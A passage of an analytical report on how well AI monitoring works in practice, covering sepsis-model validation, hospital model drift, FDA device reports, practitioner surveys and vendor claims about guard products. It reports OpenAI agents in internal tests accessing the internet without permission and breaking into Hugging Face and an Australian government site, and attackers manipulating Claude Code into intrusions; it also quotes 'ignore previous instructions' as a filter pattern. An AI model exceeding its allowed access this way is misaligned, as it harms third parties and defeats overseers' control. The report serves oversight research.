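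Comparisons by vendors need more caution. Waibl and colleagues point out that the AI Guardrails Index, which compared 24 systems in 2025, comes from a company whose products top most of the categories. Waibl and colleagues are not vendors, and a grant from the UK AI Security Institute supported their work.

**Could the attacker adapt?** A test may allow this only in part. SecureIQLab's plan for testing AI firewalls combines prepared scripts with attacks that people devise by hand. SecureIQLab (2026) adds that its software generates and adapts test scenarios, and one of its executives criticises tests that rely on unchanging scripts. But generating new scenarios for every product could still amount to a large fixed test. A buyer should ask whether the testers saw the product's responses and kept changing their attacks until something worked, how long they had, and how much they knew about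 the product.

A test report should include how many harmless requests the guard blocked, how many it was tested on, and where they came from. Buyers can check the number blocked more easily than any other figure, because almost all of their own traffic is likely to be harmless. A buyer could run the guard on 3,000 typical messages from its own users with blocking turned off, and have someone read the ones it flags. If none of the 3,000 is a false alarm, the 95% upper confidence limit on the false-alarm rate is 0.1%, as long as future messages are similar.

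## What has been observed in deployed systems

Hospitals are a good source of field evidence because they eventually record which patients fell ill or died. Researchers can compare those records with a model's earlier predictions to see how well it worked on real patients.

### The sepsis model after Michigan

Epic released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. A study published three years later found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases at Michigan. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, the model's AUROC in such outside evaluations ranged from 0.47 to 0.83. The AUROC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so random guessing would give 0.5. Researchers obtained these results by studying the records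 rather than from an alarm.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The new version sent the alerts while the old one ran silently, so both scored the same patients. AUROC improved at every site, ranging from 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version and from 0.82 to 0.92 for the new one.

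This is decent evidence that evaluating a deployed model can lead to a better one, since Epic's revision addressed problems with the first version's methods. Each site had tuned the new version on data from its own past patients, which probably explains part of the gain. But the improvement reached hospitals slowly, and in August 2025 more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original version.

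To compare the sites, the researchers set each threshold so that the new model caught 60% of sepsis cases. The threshold was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get a very different detection rate. At these thresholds, between 13% and 26% of the patients the model flagged had sepsis.

The result looks much worse if we count scores instead of patients. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and a patient can stay above the threshold for hours. At Emory, one in four flagged patients had sepsis, but staff would have to check 24 high scores to find one that came in the four hours before sepsis began. A hospital also needs the per-score figure to estimate how much work the alerts will create.

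The 60% figure also leaves out some patients. Following Epic's advice, the study ignored scores from a patient's first hour if there was no blood count yet, and it excluded patients who already met the criteria for sepsis by then. These excluded patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If we count them as missed, the model caught at most $0.60 \times 0.70 = 42\%$ of Michigan's cases.

### Four hospital models over two years

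The sepsis study covers only the period just after each site switched to the new version. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four models at a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. All four had passed their tests before release, and nobody changed the models or their thresholds during the study.

In the table, each cell gives the value before release, in the first six months of use, and after that.

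| Model | AUROC | Calibration slope | Usual wait for labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: deterioration on the ward | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 | 1–3 days |
| B: sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 | 3–14 days |
| C: diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 | 2–8 weeks |
| D: risk estimated from scans | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 | 7–30 days |

The calibration slope should be 1. A lower value means the model exaggerates the differences in risk between patients. With a slope of 0.69, if the model puts one patient's odds of sepsis at nine times another's, the real odds are only about 4.6 times as high ($9^{0.69} \approx 4.6$). A model can rank patients nearly as well as before and still misestimate each patient's risk, which matters if the hospital acts whenever the predicted risk passes a fixed level.

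In the first six months, the sepsis model's AUROC fell by 0.01, well within the margin of error, but its calibration slope had already fallen to 0.86. Kopanitsa concludes that calibration tends to fail before ranking does. Model D fits this conclusion poorly, because its AUROC fell the most of the four models while its slope stayed closest to 1. A hospital would therefore be wise to track both measures.

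Both measures need labels. Kopanitsa also looked for warning signs that don't need them. The most consistent was the share of expected inputs missing at prediction time, which a monitor can measure the same day, long before anyone confirms a diagnosis. Calibration tended to be worse when more inputs were missing, but it had little relation to changes in patients' demographics. In models A and B, the missing inputs were mainly recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished notes.

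This is a useful lead, but Kopanitsa worked from old records rather than alarms raised by a live monitor, so the study gives neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate for missing inputs. Each model also has only 18 to 24 monthly readings. Two things that both get steadily worse over two years will look related even if they aren't. The main analysis allows for a trend over time, but with so few readings it can't rule out a coincidence of this kind.

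Kopanitsa also left out any model that staff retrained or adjusted during the study. That is sensible for measuring how models decay on their own, but it excludes cases where someone noticed a problem and fixed it.

Some models lose less performance after deployment. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* describes a COVID-19 model whose AUROC stayed near 0.70 over 19 weeks of use, ranging from 0.66 to 0.74. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* reports a modest drop in AUROC for a model that predicts death after surgery. But the original data included outpatients, while the deployed model scored only inpatients. Outpatients rarely die after minor operations, so they are easy to classify, and removing them would lower the AUROC even if the model worked exactly as before.

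Many hospitals cannot detect either kind of drop. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national sample in which 58.1% of US hospitals monitored deployed models in 2024 and 47.4% did not evaluate the models' accuracy. Few accounts of monitoring in daily operation have been published. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, which tests a monitoring service in simulation, mentions only a few recent ones.

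### Recalls and adverse-event reports

Companies must get permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell medical devices, including many that contain AI. The FDA collects reports of malfunctions, injuries and deaths in a database called MAUDE. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* looked for reports on 691 AI-enabled devices and found 489, all about 36 of those devices. Of these reports, 458 were of malfunctions, 30 of injuries and one of a death.

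The count of one death may not mean the devices are safe. The 655 devices with no reports may be reliable, hospitals may rarely use them, or they may fail without anyone noticing. Report counts are also hard to interpret without knowing how often each device is used. A device with ten reports in a million scans has a much better record than a device with one report in a thousand scans, even though it has more reports.

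A report depends on someone realising that the device was at fault. Suppose an AI tool and a radiologist both miss a tumour, and another hospital finds it a year later. The second hospital may not know that the first one used AI. A gradual decline in performance is even less likely to be reported, because each mistake looks like an ordinary one. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* questions how well a system designed for all medical devices captures the problems particular to AI.

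The way researchers classify the reports also does little to separate failures of AI models from ordinary software faults. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* sorted the reports into 27 broad types of problem, one of which covers software, both ordinary programs and AI systems. That category could include both a model that has drifted and a program that crashes on opening.

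There is often no published baseline to compare with, since manufacturers had reported no safety assessment for 71.8% of the 691 devices.

Recalls are stronger evidence of a fault than single reports, because a company or the regulator has decided that the device needs correcting or removing. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls* links missing clinical performance data to the risk of a recall. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) examined the same link in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, and also whether recalls were associated with the manufacturer being publicly traded.

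A link between missing data and recalls could well mean that untested devices fail more often, which would be a good reason to test them. But recalls, like entries in a register, also depend on how many people are looking for faults, and a large company has more customers who might find one.

### An espionage campaign that Anthropic caught

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected suspicious activity on its systems, which an investigation showed was an espionage campaign. A group that Anthropic believes was Chinese state-sponsored had manipulated Claude Code, the company's programming tool, into trying to break into about 30 targets around the world. The group succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic made the campaign public on 13 November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Reveals it Detected and Stymied a Recent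 Cyber Breach* gives more of the company's account.

Anthropic very probably prevented some harm by disrupting the campaign, though not to the targets that the group had already broken into. The case is also better evidence than a fixed test in one respect, because Anthropic detected real attackers who had a strong reason to avoid notice.

The case doesn't show how often Anthropic detects such campaigns, because the company would have had the same success to report whether it had caught all of them or only one in twenty. Its full report describes its safeguards against misuse as "generally effective", which may be true, but the case is not enough to confirm it. The account of what happened is also Anthropic's own, and Fortune (2025) relayed the company's claim that it had thwarted the attack.

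### Two late discoveries at OpenAI

OpenAI's best-known incidents of 2026 involved models in internal training and testing, not products in public use. They are still relevant to monitoring because OpenAI had software monitoring for unusual activity and staff assigned to respond. The dates below come from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the intrusion at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

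| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team observes internet access that OpenAI had not allowed |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff link the activity to a test and advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | A second alert leads OpenAI to take an affected internal service offline |
| 7 July | The tests resume |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
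| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | A third alert at OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |

OpenAI made the connection nine days after the intrusion began. Its software had raised the first alert two weeks before the intrusion, but the people who investigated that alert did not recognise how serious it was. OpenAI admits that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response. CyberScoop, reporting on the same document, dates the behaviour behind the intrusion to more than two months before the intrusion itself.

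Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that a language model sorts the company's security alerts and that a combination of these alerts revealed an intrusion. The company published the disclosure five days after the intrusion began. It also changed its system so that a serious alert now reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week. The intruders had moved through its systems over a weekend, so the previous arrangement may have delayed its response.

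Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face could have identified the source as easily alone. OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. A monitor that covers only one organisation's systems may record too little of an incident to show what happened.

Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse only the part of the incident from 7 to 13 July. That period excludes all three alerts. An outside review of how OpenAI handled the alerts would be more useful for understanding why detection took so long.

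OpenAI also ran the automatic review system from its public products on a set of records from the incident, and reports that the system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. This suggests that using it earlier might have helped. However, OpenAI already knew that these records contained an attack, and its report gives no false-alarm rate for ordinary tests. The 27 June alert also failed for a reason other than a missing flag.

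On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI has found no evidence that the agent accessed anyone's medical records. The company discovered the breach while reviewing old training and test runs after the Hugging Face incident, not through an alarm (IT-Online, *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, 2026).

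TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates the discovery to 11 August, 54 days after the breach. OpenAI notified Services Australia, the agency responsible for the site, 30 days after the discovery by emailing an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show that the agency's staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email.

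A better monitor could have shortened the first 54 days, but not the month OpenAI took to write an email or the day and a half the email went unread. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and accepted that it should have responded better.

### Why field records rarely give a detection rate

Calculating a monitor's detection rate requires the number of failures it missed, but field records usually provide only the number it caught. At the start of August 2026, a list of serious incidents involving OpenAI's agents would have included Hugging Face but not the Medicare breach, which had already happened but which nobody had found. OpenAI found it because an earlier incident had prompted the company to search what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Few organisations will search on that scale without a strong reason, and even such a search can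 miss failures.

An organisation can estimate how many harmful cases its monitor missed by reviewing a random sample of those it did not flag. Suppose a monitor flags 500 harmful conversations and leaves a million others unflagged. If reviewers read 3,000 of the unflagged conversations and find three harmful ones, the best estimate is that the monitor missed 1,000, for a detection rate of 33%. Because this estimate rests on only three cases, the 95% interval for the number missed runs from about 200 to 2,900, which corresponds to a detection rate between 15% and 71%. A sample of this size would almost certainly contain no examples of something as rare as a state-sponsored espionage campaign.

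Comparing two separate searches can also help estimate how many failures were missed. If a hospital's monitor finds 20 failures, an audit finds 15, and 10 are on both lists, then the monitor caught two-thirds of the failures the audit found. If it caught the same share of all failures, there were about 30 in total, and both searches missed about five. This works only if the two searches are independent. In practice, both are likely to find the obvious failures and miss the subtle ones, so the real number missed is probably higher.

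The same problem affects claims about how often models fail. One widely quoted figure is that 91% of machine-learning models get worse over time. *High Time for Pathology AI* traces it to a study by Vela and colleagues, who found a decline in 91% of 128 combinations of a model and a dataset. The paper warns that this is not an estimate of how many AI tools in pathology will get worse. Such an estimate would have to start with a list of the tools in use, including those that nobody has complained about.

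### Whether monitoring prevented harm

None of the hospital studies above compared patients' outcomes with and without a monitor. Kopanitsa measured how well the models worked, and Wong and colleagues measured accuracy and the number of alerts. Evidence about patient outcomes is scarce even for the models themselves. One recent article is titled *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*.

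The Anthropic case is the most direct evidence here that monitoring reduced harm, because we can see how monitoring would have reduced it. We don't know by how much, because nobody can say how many of the remaining targets the attackers would have broken into.

A hospital could compare the year before it installed a monitor with the year after, but it should use a measure that it records in the same way with or without the monitor, such as deaths from sepsis. Counts of recorded failures could mislead it. Suppose its models fail ten times a year and staff notice three of these failures. After the hospital installs a monitor, it records eight failures a year and fixes them quickly. Patients are better off, but the models appear much less reliable because recorded failures have risen from three to eight.

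A monitor can also seem effective because of when it was installed. Hospitals may be most likely to buy one after an unusually bad year, and the next year would probably be better anyway. A hospital group that plans to install monitors everywhere could avoid this problem by doing so in random order and comparing the hospitals that already have one with those still waiting.

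## What practitioners report about monitoring

Researchers can use hospital records to check whether fewer patients died after a hospital installed a monitor. To learn whether anyone read its alarms, they have to ask the people who work with monitors.

The NIST report by Rao and colleagues is the broadest attempt to collect what practitioners report about monitoring. In April and May 2025 they held three online workshops with 33 experts from US federal agencies, 26 invited experts from outside government, and 157 people from a NIST-run consortium. These figures add up to 216, although an appendix gives a total of over 250. The report credits more than ten agencies and about 200 outside experts. Two reviewers then sorted the participants' statements, along with excerpts from 87 papers, by type of monitoring and type of problem. Nobody recorded the workshops, so the quotations come from notes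 and are only "near-verbatim".

The report is good evidence that certain problems exist, but not of how common they are, because it doesn't give the number of people who shared each complaint. It also can't show how often monitoring works well, because the organisers asked mainly about gaps, barriers and concerns. In the largest workshop, about 84 of the 157 participants described themselves as academic researchers and about 42 said they deployed or distributed AI systems, though people could choose more than one role.

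### "Has anyone assessed them?"

One participant asked, "Are there aftermarket third-party/commercial tools available for monitoring? Has anyone assessed them?" Others complained that there were no standards to judge monitoring against, and one said it was "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". Another said that teams calculate metrics differently, which makes it hard to build one monitoring platform for a whole organisation.

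In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 academic sources and 57 others, such as practitioners' guides and product documentation. Of the 78 sources that presented a monitoring method or tool, 45 gave no formal evaluation, 24 reported tests offline or under controlled conditions, and only nine evaluated monitoring in live use, even though the reviewers were looking specifically for work on systems in use.

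These figures count sources, not products, and a vendor may have run tests that it never published. For guard models, the answer has improved since the participant asked, because Waibl and colleagues have compared 33 systems that can do this job. For generative AI as a whole, though, Naveed and colleagues found that most of the evidence still comes from outside the academic literature and from vendors' claims.

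### Alarms that engineers ignore

*Operationalizing Machine Learning* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 18 engineers who looked after models in use. Six each worked at small, medium-sized and large companies, on products ranging from self-driving cars to advertising. The researchers found them through professional contacts and online groups, and two-thirds worked in the western United States. The interviews took place in 2021 and 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, so they mostly cover older kinds of model.

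Many of the engineers had set alerts on every input and every prediction. One engineer described people "getting bombed with these alerts". Another, who worked on recommendations at a large company, said "You typically ignore most alerts". This engineer guessed that 90% needed no immediate action and could remember only one critical alert in years. People who stop responding to alarms because so few matter are said to have alert fatigue.

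This agrees with Singh's simulation, in which the population stability index raised false alarms almost constantly on small daily batches. An engineer at a cloud computing company said that "no one knows how to set" the thresholds, which is plausible given how much the right threshold for Epic's sepsis model varied between hospitals.

The interviews describe how engineers respond to alerts, which the controlled tests didn't measure. Shankar and colleagues report that engineers silenced alerts and could therefore miss real drops in performance. But the 90% figure is one person's guess, and an alert that needs no immediate action isn't necessarily false.

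Knowing which alarms to ignore can also be a skill. *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2024), a later paper on the same interviews, reports that experienced engineers preferred to read and filter alerts themselves rather than turn them off. Suppose a monitor raises 100 alarms, 10 of them real, and an engineer has time to investigate 10. On average, an engineer who chooses at random will find one real problem, while one who knows the system well enough to choose real alarms half the time will find five.

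That skill is hard to pass on. At one company, new engineers "freak out" when they first have to handle alerts, so they start by shadowing a colleague. Five of the 18 engineers described a related problem. When the person who wrote the data checks leaves, nobody else can work out why the limits were set as they were. A controlled test of a monitor misses this problem because the person who set up the monitor is still there.

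Alert fatigue has not gone away since those interviews. In *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 91 people in 11 countries, who also reported alert fatigue, extra work and trouble setting thresholds. The researchers recruited 63 of them mainly through LinkedIn messages and paid the other 28 through a survey website. More than a third lived in Pakistan and about half had three years' experience or less, so the group is quite different from the engineers interviewed in the western United States. Both groups made the same complaint, which makes the finding more credible. Yet only one of the 136 studies in the earlier review by Naveed and colleagues aimed to prevent alert fatigue.

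### Late labels and broken data

Practitioners also agree with the proofs and experiments about labels. An engineer in finance told Shankar and colleagues that feedback on predictions came at least two weeks late and sometimes never came. The engineer called this "the number one problem" and couldn't understand why monitoring tools didn't address it. Participants in the NIST workshops also complained about a shortage of good labelled data.

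It's less clear whether academics neglect the problem of scarce labels. Naveed and colleagues reviewed 136 studies and found that 8% of the industry and other informal literature gave scarce labels as a reason for monitoring, compared with 3% of the formal literature. They suggest that academics often assume labels are available. But they excluded papers that only present a method for detecting drift, and many academics who work on monitoring without labels write papers of that kind.

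Much of the research emphasizes drift more than the engineers did. Most of those who discussed slow, natural drift weren't worried about it, because they retrained their models often. One engineer's company retrained every day, and another engineer couldn't think of a good example of the problem.

Frequent retraining works well if labels arrive quickly. A company that recommends products knows within seconds whether a customer clicked, but a hospital that buys a model from a supplier may wait weeks for diagnoses and may not be able to retrain the model at all. Kopanitsa's four hospital models, which nobody retrained, all became less accurate. The engineers were probably right about their own systems, but their experience doesn't show that hospitals can stop monitoring for drift.

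The engineers worried more about data that arrived broken. One described a dataset that should have covered 50 US states but had only 40. Another found that half the values in one input had been missing for a "long time". This fits Kopanitsa's finding about missing inputs in the hospital models, so a count of missing values is a sensible first monitor.

Monitoring misses some faults. An engineer working on self-driving cars recalled a code change that would have swapped the labels in the training data. A colleague happened to notice it while reading the code. The engineer thought the mistake would have reduced the deployed model's accuracy only slightly, and knew of no other way anyone would have found it.

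Abdelkader, Abdelrazek and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Robustness in ML-enabled Software Systems*, asked people to choose their five main difficulties with models in use. The most common choice, made by 19 of 30 people, was silent failure, in which a model gives a wrong answer without an error message. Inputs unlike the training data came second with 17, and nine chose adversarial attacks.

When the researchers asked how people discover that a model is going wrong, 19 respondents mentioned feedback from users and 16 mentioned monitoring tools. The difference is too small to show which is more common, but the answers suggest that users are an important part of monitoring, as the nurses were at Michigan. But users can report only what they notice, and a borrower whom a bank wrongly rejects may never learn that the model made a mistake.

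This survey is weaker evidence than the others. Of the 85 people who agreed to take part, only 33 finished, and the researchers used 30 of those responses. Three of the 30 had never deployed a model. The researchers also asked for opinions on their own proposed system, which detects unusual and hostile inputs and returns error codes. People interested in those problems may therefore have been more likely to finish the questionnaire.

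### Logs, privacy and cost

Participants in the NIST workshops often had neither all the data in one place nor permission to use it, both of which researchers usually have in a controlled test. An AI product may run across several services, each with its own logs, and Rao and colleagues report that people struggle to combine these logs. Companies that use another company's application may not be able to see what it does with their data. Employees may also use AI tools through personal accounts, which their employer can't monitor.

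The detailed logs that David C recommends for identifying attacks can reduce privacy because they can contain a patient's symptoms or a customer's finances. One workshop participant asked how to check a system's reliability from its logs while protecting privacy, and the report has no general solution. Removing names may not be enough, because the time and details of someone's activity can identify them.

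Participants also mentioned the cost of computing, storage and human reviewers, and the difficulty of hiring people who know what to look for. One said that developers need customers' support to build monitoring features, since otherwise there is "no incentive [for] customers to pay for the extra feature". Others mentioned a lack of incentives to report incidents. Failures often harm people other than those who would pay for monitoring. For example, if a bank's model wrongly rejects applicants, the applicants are harmed, but the bank would have to pay for the monitor.

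These pressures may help explain why many models have no monitor. Naveed and colleagues cite a survey by Zimelewicz and colleagues in which 188 practitioners indicated that most models in use go unmonitored. An experiment on how well a monitor detects failures doesn't measure how many organisations would pay to run it.

### Who acts on an alarm

Several participants in the NIST workshops didn't know who was supposed to respond to a problem. "If anything is found, who can act on it?" one asked. This confusion is related to the lack of plans for handling anomalies mentioned earlier. Even excellent detection may not help if nobody knows who should act on the results.

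Six of the 18 engineers described a rota in which one engineer at a time is responsible for a model, usually for a week or two, and writes a report on anything that went wrong. Even so, ten of the 18 mentioned a shared backlog of faults, which was often too long for the team to deal with in good time.

Engineers under this pressure often choose a quick repair. One engineer's model failed to recognise the name of Egypt's president because people spell it in many ways. Retraining would have meant going through all the training data again, so the engineer added a rule that matched similar spellings. That was reasonable, but such rules accumulate. An engineer at a large company said that removing old rules was too risky, even after the model had improved, because nobody could be sure what else would break.

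An alarm can also be more useful for explaining a failure than for preventing one. The engineer in finance used a monitoring service's measurements mainly to answer people who asked why performance had dropped. Asked whether they could prevent the drop, the engineer said "Probably not". Only two of the 18 engineers made this complaint about monitoring services, and the services have had four years to improve. Buyers still have good reason to ask vendors for cases in which an alarm led someone to prevent harm.

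The NIST workshops took place before the models of 2026, and Rao and colleagues stopped adding papers in June 2025. Workshop participants raised the cost of monitoring agents on long tasks, and one asked whether a model might try to subvert its own monitoring, but they could not draw on incidents like the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI's response to its alert of 27 June 2026 suggests that the participants' complaint about missing plans still applies, and it is likely to remain relevant longer than any list of technical problems.

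Organisations could replace some of these opinions with measurements by recording every alarm, whether anyone acted on it and how long that took. One large company in the interviews already had a tool for this. Its engineer gave the example of an alert that went off 1,000 times and that staff ignored 45% of the time. The company would also have to check how many of the ignored alarms were real to calculate how many true alarms get a timely response.

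## What vendors claim and what the law asks them to prove

Companies choosing a monitor often have to rely on vendors' claims. These range from lists of features to promises of safety, and buyers need different evidence for each kind.

| Kind of claim | Invented example | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| A feature exists | "Scans every prompt" | A trial in which the buyer sends prompts and checks the logs |
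| Someone measured a detection rate | "Catches 95% of attacks" | A test report covering the attacks, the false-alarm rate and whether the attackers could adapt |
| Risk falls | "Halves losses from attacks" | A comparison of harm with and without the product |
| The system is safe | "Makes your chatbot secure" | An upper limit on harm from the whole system, and the conditions under which it holds |

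### From features to safety

*Prisma AIRS*, a product page from the security company Palo Alto Networks, says that its product for protecting AI systems detects malicious prompts and suspicious behaviour. A buyer could check this claim about features in an afternoon, but it would also be true of a product that detected one malicious prompt in ten.

CrowdStrike, another security company, advertises a product that monitors AI agents. Its autumn 2026 product page, *Falcon Guardian*, gives a 99% detection rate for prompt attacks, which a footnote attributes to internal benchmark testing. The page gives no false-alarm rate or details of the attacks. The 99% may well be right for that benchmark, but unlike F5's similar score, it didn't come from an outside lab.

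On the same page, CrowdStrike claims that its product helps customers reduce the risk from AI tools their employees use without approval. This is plausible, since a company can't protect a tool it doesn't know about. To show that the product reduces this risk, CrowdStrike would need to compare incidents at similar companies with and without it.

Some vendors come close to promising safety. In December 2025, CrowdStrike (2025) announced a platform that "secures every layer of enterprise AI". Palo Alto Networks' *It's time to fight AI with AI*, as it stood in April 2025, told customers to prepare to "stop zero-day threats in zero time for any AI application". A zero-day threat is one that defenders have not seen before. Taken literally, this claim could not be supported by any test, because it covers attacks and applications that don't exist yet. Experienced security buyers probably treat it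 as a slogan, but a hospital buying its first guard might take it literally.

Older claims about model monitoring were just as strong. In May 2021, Robust Intelligence's *Is your AI model ready for production?* described the company's testing platform as a way of "eliminating AI failures". The rest of the article gives good reasons to doubt this: an average accuracy figure can hide groups of inputs on which a model consistently fails, and it is hard to guarantee how outsiders will use a model. Fast Company's *This company's software is designed to protect against AI disasters*, an undated profile, reports that Robust Intelligence's AI Firewall can prevent bad data from reaching a model.

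Cube, a start-up, aimed to sell "AI safety as a service". Creative Destruction Lab's *Cube*, an undated profile from a programme for start-ups, describes tools that monitor models, predict failures and can be added with one line of code. Their algorithms focused on "guaranteeing the reliability of ML models". The profile gives no failure rate or conditions for that guarantee, so it's fairer to read it as a description of what the company hoped to build.

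### What the contract promises

CrowdStrike's *Terms and Conditions*, the company's standard contract for all its products, is much more cautious than its advertisements. The customer agrees, under a clause headed "No Guarantee", that CrowdStrike does not guarantee that it will find all threats, vulnerabilities or malware.

CrowdStrike promises that its products will work without "Error", which the contract defines as a reproducible failure to perform substantially as the technical documentation describes. If a product breaks this promise, CrowdStrike must either try to fix the problem or end the licence and refund the unused part of the subscription.

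Suppose a guard misses a prompt injection and an agent emails a customer list to an attacker. The customer that bought the guard could probably claim under this warranty only if the documentation promised to detect that kind of attack and someone could reproduce the failure. Even then, the remedy would be a repair or a refund. With a few exceptions, mostly about intellectual property, the contract also excludes liability for lost profits and lost data, and caps liability at the fees for that product over the subscription. A customer that paid $60,000 for the guard and lost $2 million could recover at most $60,000.

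The contract replaces earlier communications between the two sides on the same subject, so a customer would probably struggle to rely on the advertised 99% in a breach-of-contract claim. The customer may compare CrowdStrike's products with others for its own use but may not publish any performance data, so it couldn't warn anyone else if it repeated the benchmark and got 80%.

CrowdStrike also excludes uses in which a failure could cause death, severe injury or property damage, and makes the customer responsible for safe use in such settings. A hospital that wanted to guard an agent that adjusts ventilators would therefore need a different contract or product.

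None of this shows that CrowdStrike's products work badly. Companies have good reason to limit what they owe when a product fails, and a large customer may be able to negotiate better terms. Other vendors' contracts may also differ. CrowdStrike went further with one product, a service for protecting computers, by offering customers a warranty of up to $1 million for expenses if the service failed to protect them. In its undated announcement of the offer, CrowdStrike said such warranties had been missing from cybersecurity. The warranty doesn't guarantee that no breach will happen, but it gives the company a financial reason to prevent one.

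### The case for imperfect protection

Vendors can fairly reply that absolute safety is not the normal standard for security products. People use spam filters that miss some spam, because without a filter they would receive all of it.

Suppose hostile prompts cost a company $400,000 a year, and a guard would prevent half of this loss. If the guard's price and the harmless messages it blocks cost the company $120,000 a year, the company comes out $80,000 ahead, even though $200,000 of harm remains. The company can decide using reasonable estimates of these figures, without a guarantee. A second layer, such as strict limits on what the agent can do, could reduce the remaining harm.

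Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, use similar reasoning to decide when a company should pay for a robust model, meaning one that is hard to fool with altered inputs. Such models usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Let $A$ be the ordinary model's accuracy, $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks, and $z$ the accuracy that the robust model gives up. Raff and colleagues assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, and that the robust model handles attacks as accurately as any other input. If all mistakes cost the same, the two models are equally good when

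$$z = pA$$

If the standard model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of inputs, a robust model is worth using only if it is at most 0.95 percentage points less accurate. If attacks make up only one input in 10,000, the limit falls to 0.01 points, and few robust models would meet it.

The answer changes if attacks are expensive. When a successful attack costs $c$ times as much as an ordinary mistake, the same model gives

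$$z = \frac{c\,pA}{(1-p) + c\,p}$$

If $c$ is 100, the company facing one attack in 10,000 inputs can accept a loss of about 0.94 points. A bank might be in this position, because an honest borrower who got a loan by mistake may repay some of it, but a fraudster may have moved the money abroad.

These sums leave out the cost of training, and Raff and colleagues report that training a robust model can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing. They conclude that most companies should first try cheaper measures outside the model, such as requiring a credit card for access or adding hand-written rules. They also recommend auditing a random sample of predictions, which puts an upper limit on $p$.

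They make an exception for the antivirus product Cylance. Researchers studied the software, worked out which text it treated as a sign of a harmless file, and added that text to malware. Anyone could buy the product and do the same, so making the model more robust was one of the few options.

The weakest part of this analysis is $p$, which Raff and colleagues set to low, medium or about zero for each kind of attack, largely by their own judgement. They also wrote mainly about older predictive models. Attacks on language models may be more common, since hiding an instruction in a CV takes no knowledge of machine learning. The method still works with a higher $p$. It supports the vendors' argument that reducing risk is worth paying for, but it also gives buyers a reason to ask whether a free rule would do the same job as the product.

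### A guarantee with limits

Vendors could promise more than CrowdStrike's standard contract does without promising safety. *The Spherical Cow of ML Security*, an undated opinion piece from the AI security community AI Village, proposes that contracts state how well a model will perform, how the two sides will measure this, and how quickly the vendor will fix a shortfall.

A contract might require a guard to catch at least 90% of 1,000 new attacks each month and to block no more than one in 1,000 harmless messages. An outside tester would write the attacks, and the vendor would have 14 days to fix a failure or refund the month's fee. The customer could enforce this guarantee, but it would cover only the guard's performance under test conditions and wouldn't limit the harm that the customer's chatbot could do.

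The essay acknowledges that such promises can be hard to measure and expensive to keep. Spam reports, for example, arrive late and depend on users' moods. An average can also hide the failures that matter most. A product that catches 99.995% of all malware but only 99% of ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, misses ransomware 200 times as often as malware in general. A customer worried about ransomware would want a separate figure for it.

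According to the essay, antivirus software proves that the idea works because its vendors already guarantee their error rates and response times. But CrowdStrike, which sells this kind of software, doesn't guarantee error rates in its standard contract. Such guarantees may be common in negotiated contracts, but a buyer shouldn't assume they are standard.

### "Stop" and "reduce"

In his article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C tells readers to "beware" products that claim to "stop" prompt injection, and to prefer vendors who understand how their products reduce it. He warns security teams that no product will remove all the risk. He is especially wary of filters that look for known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways.

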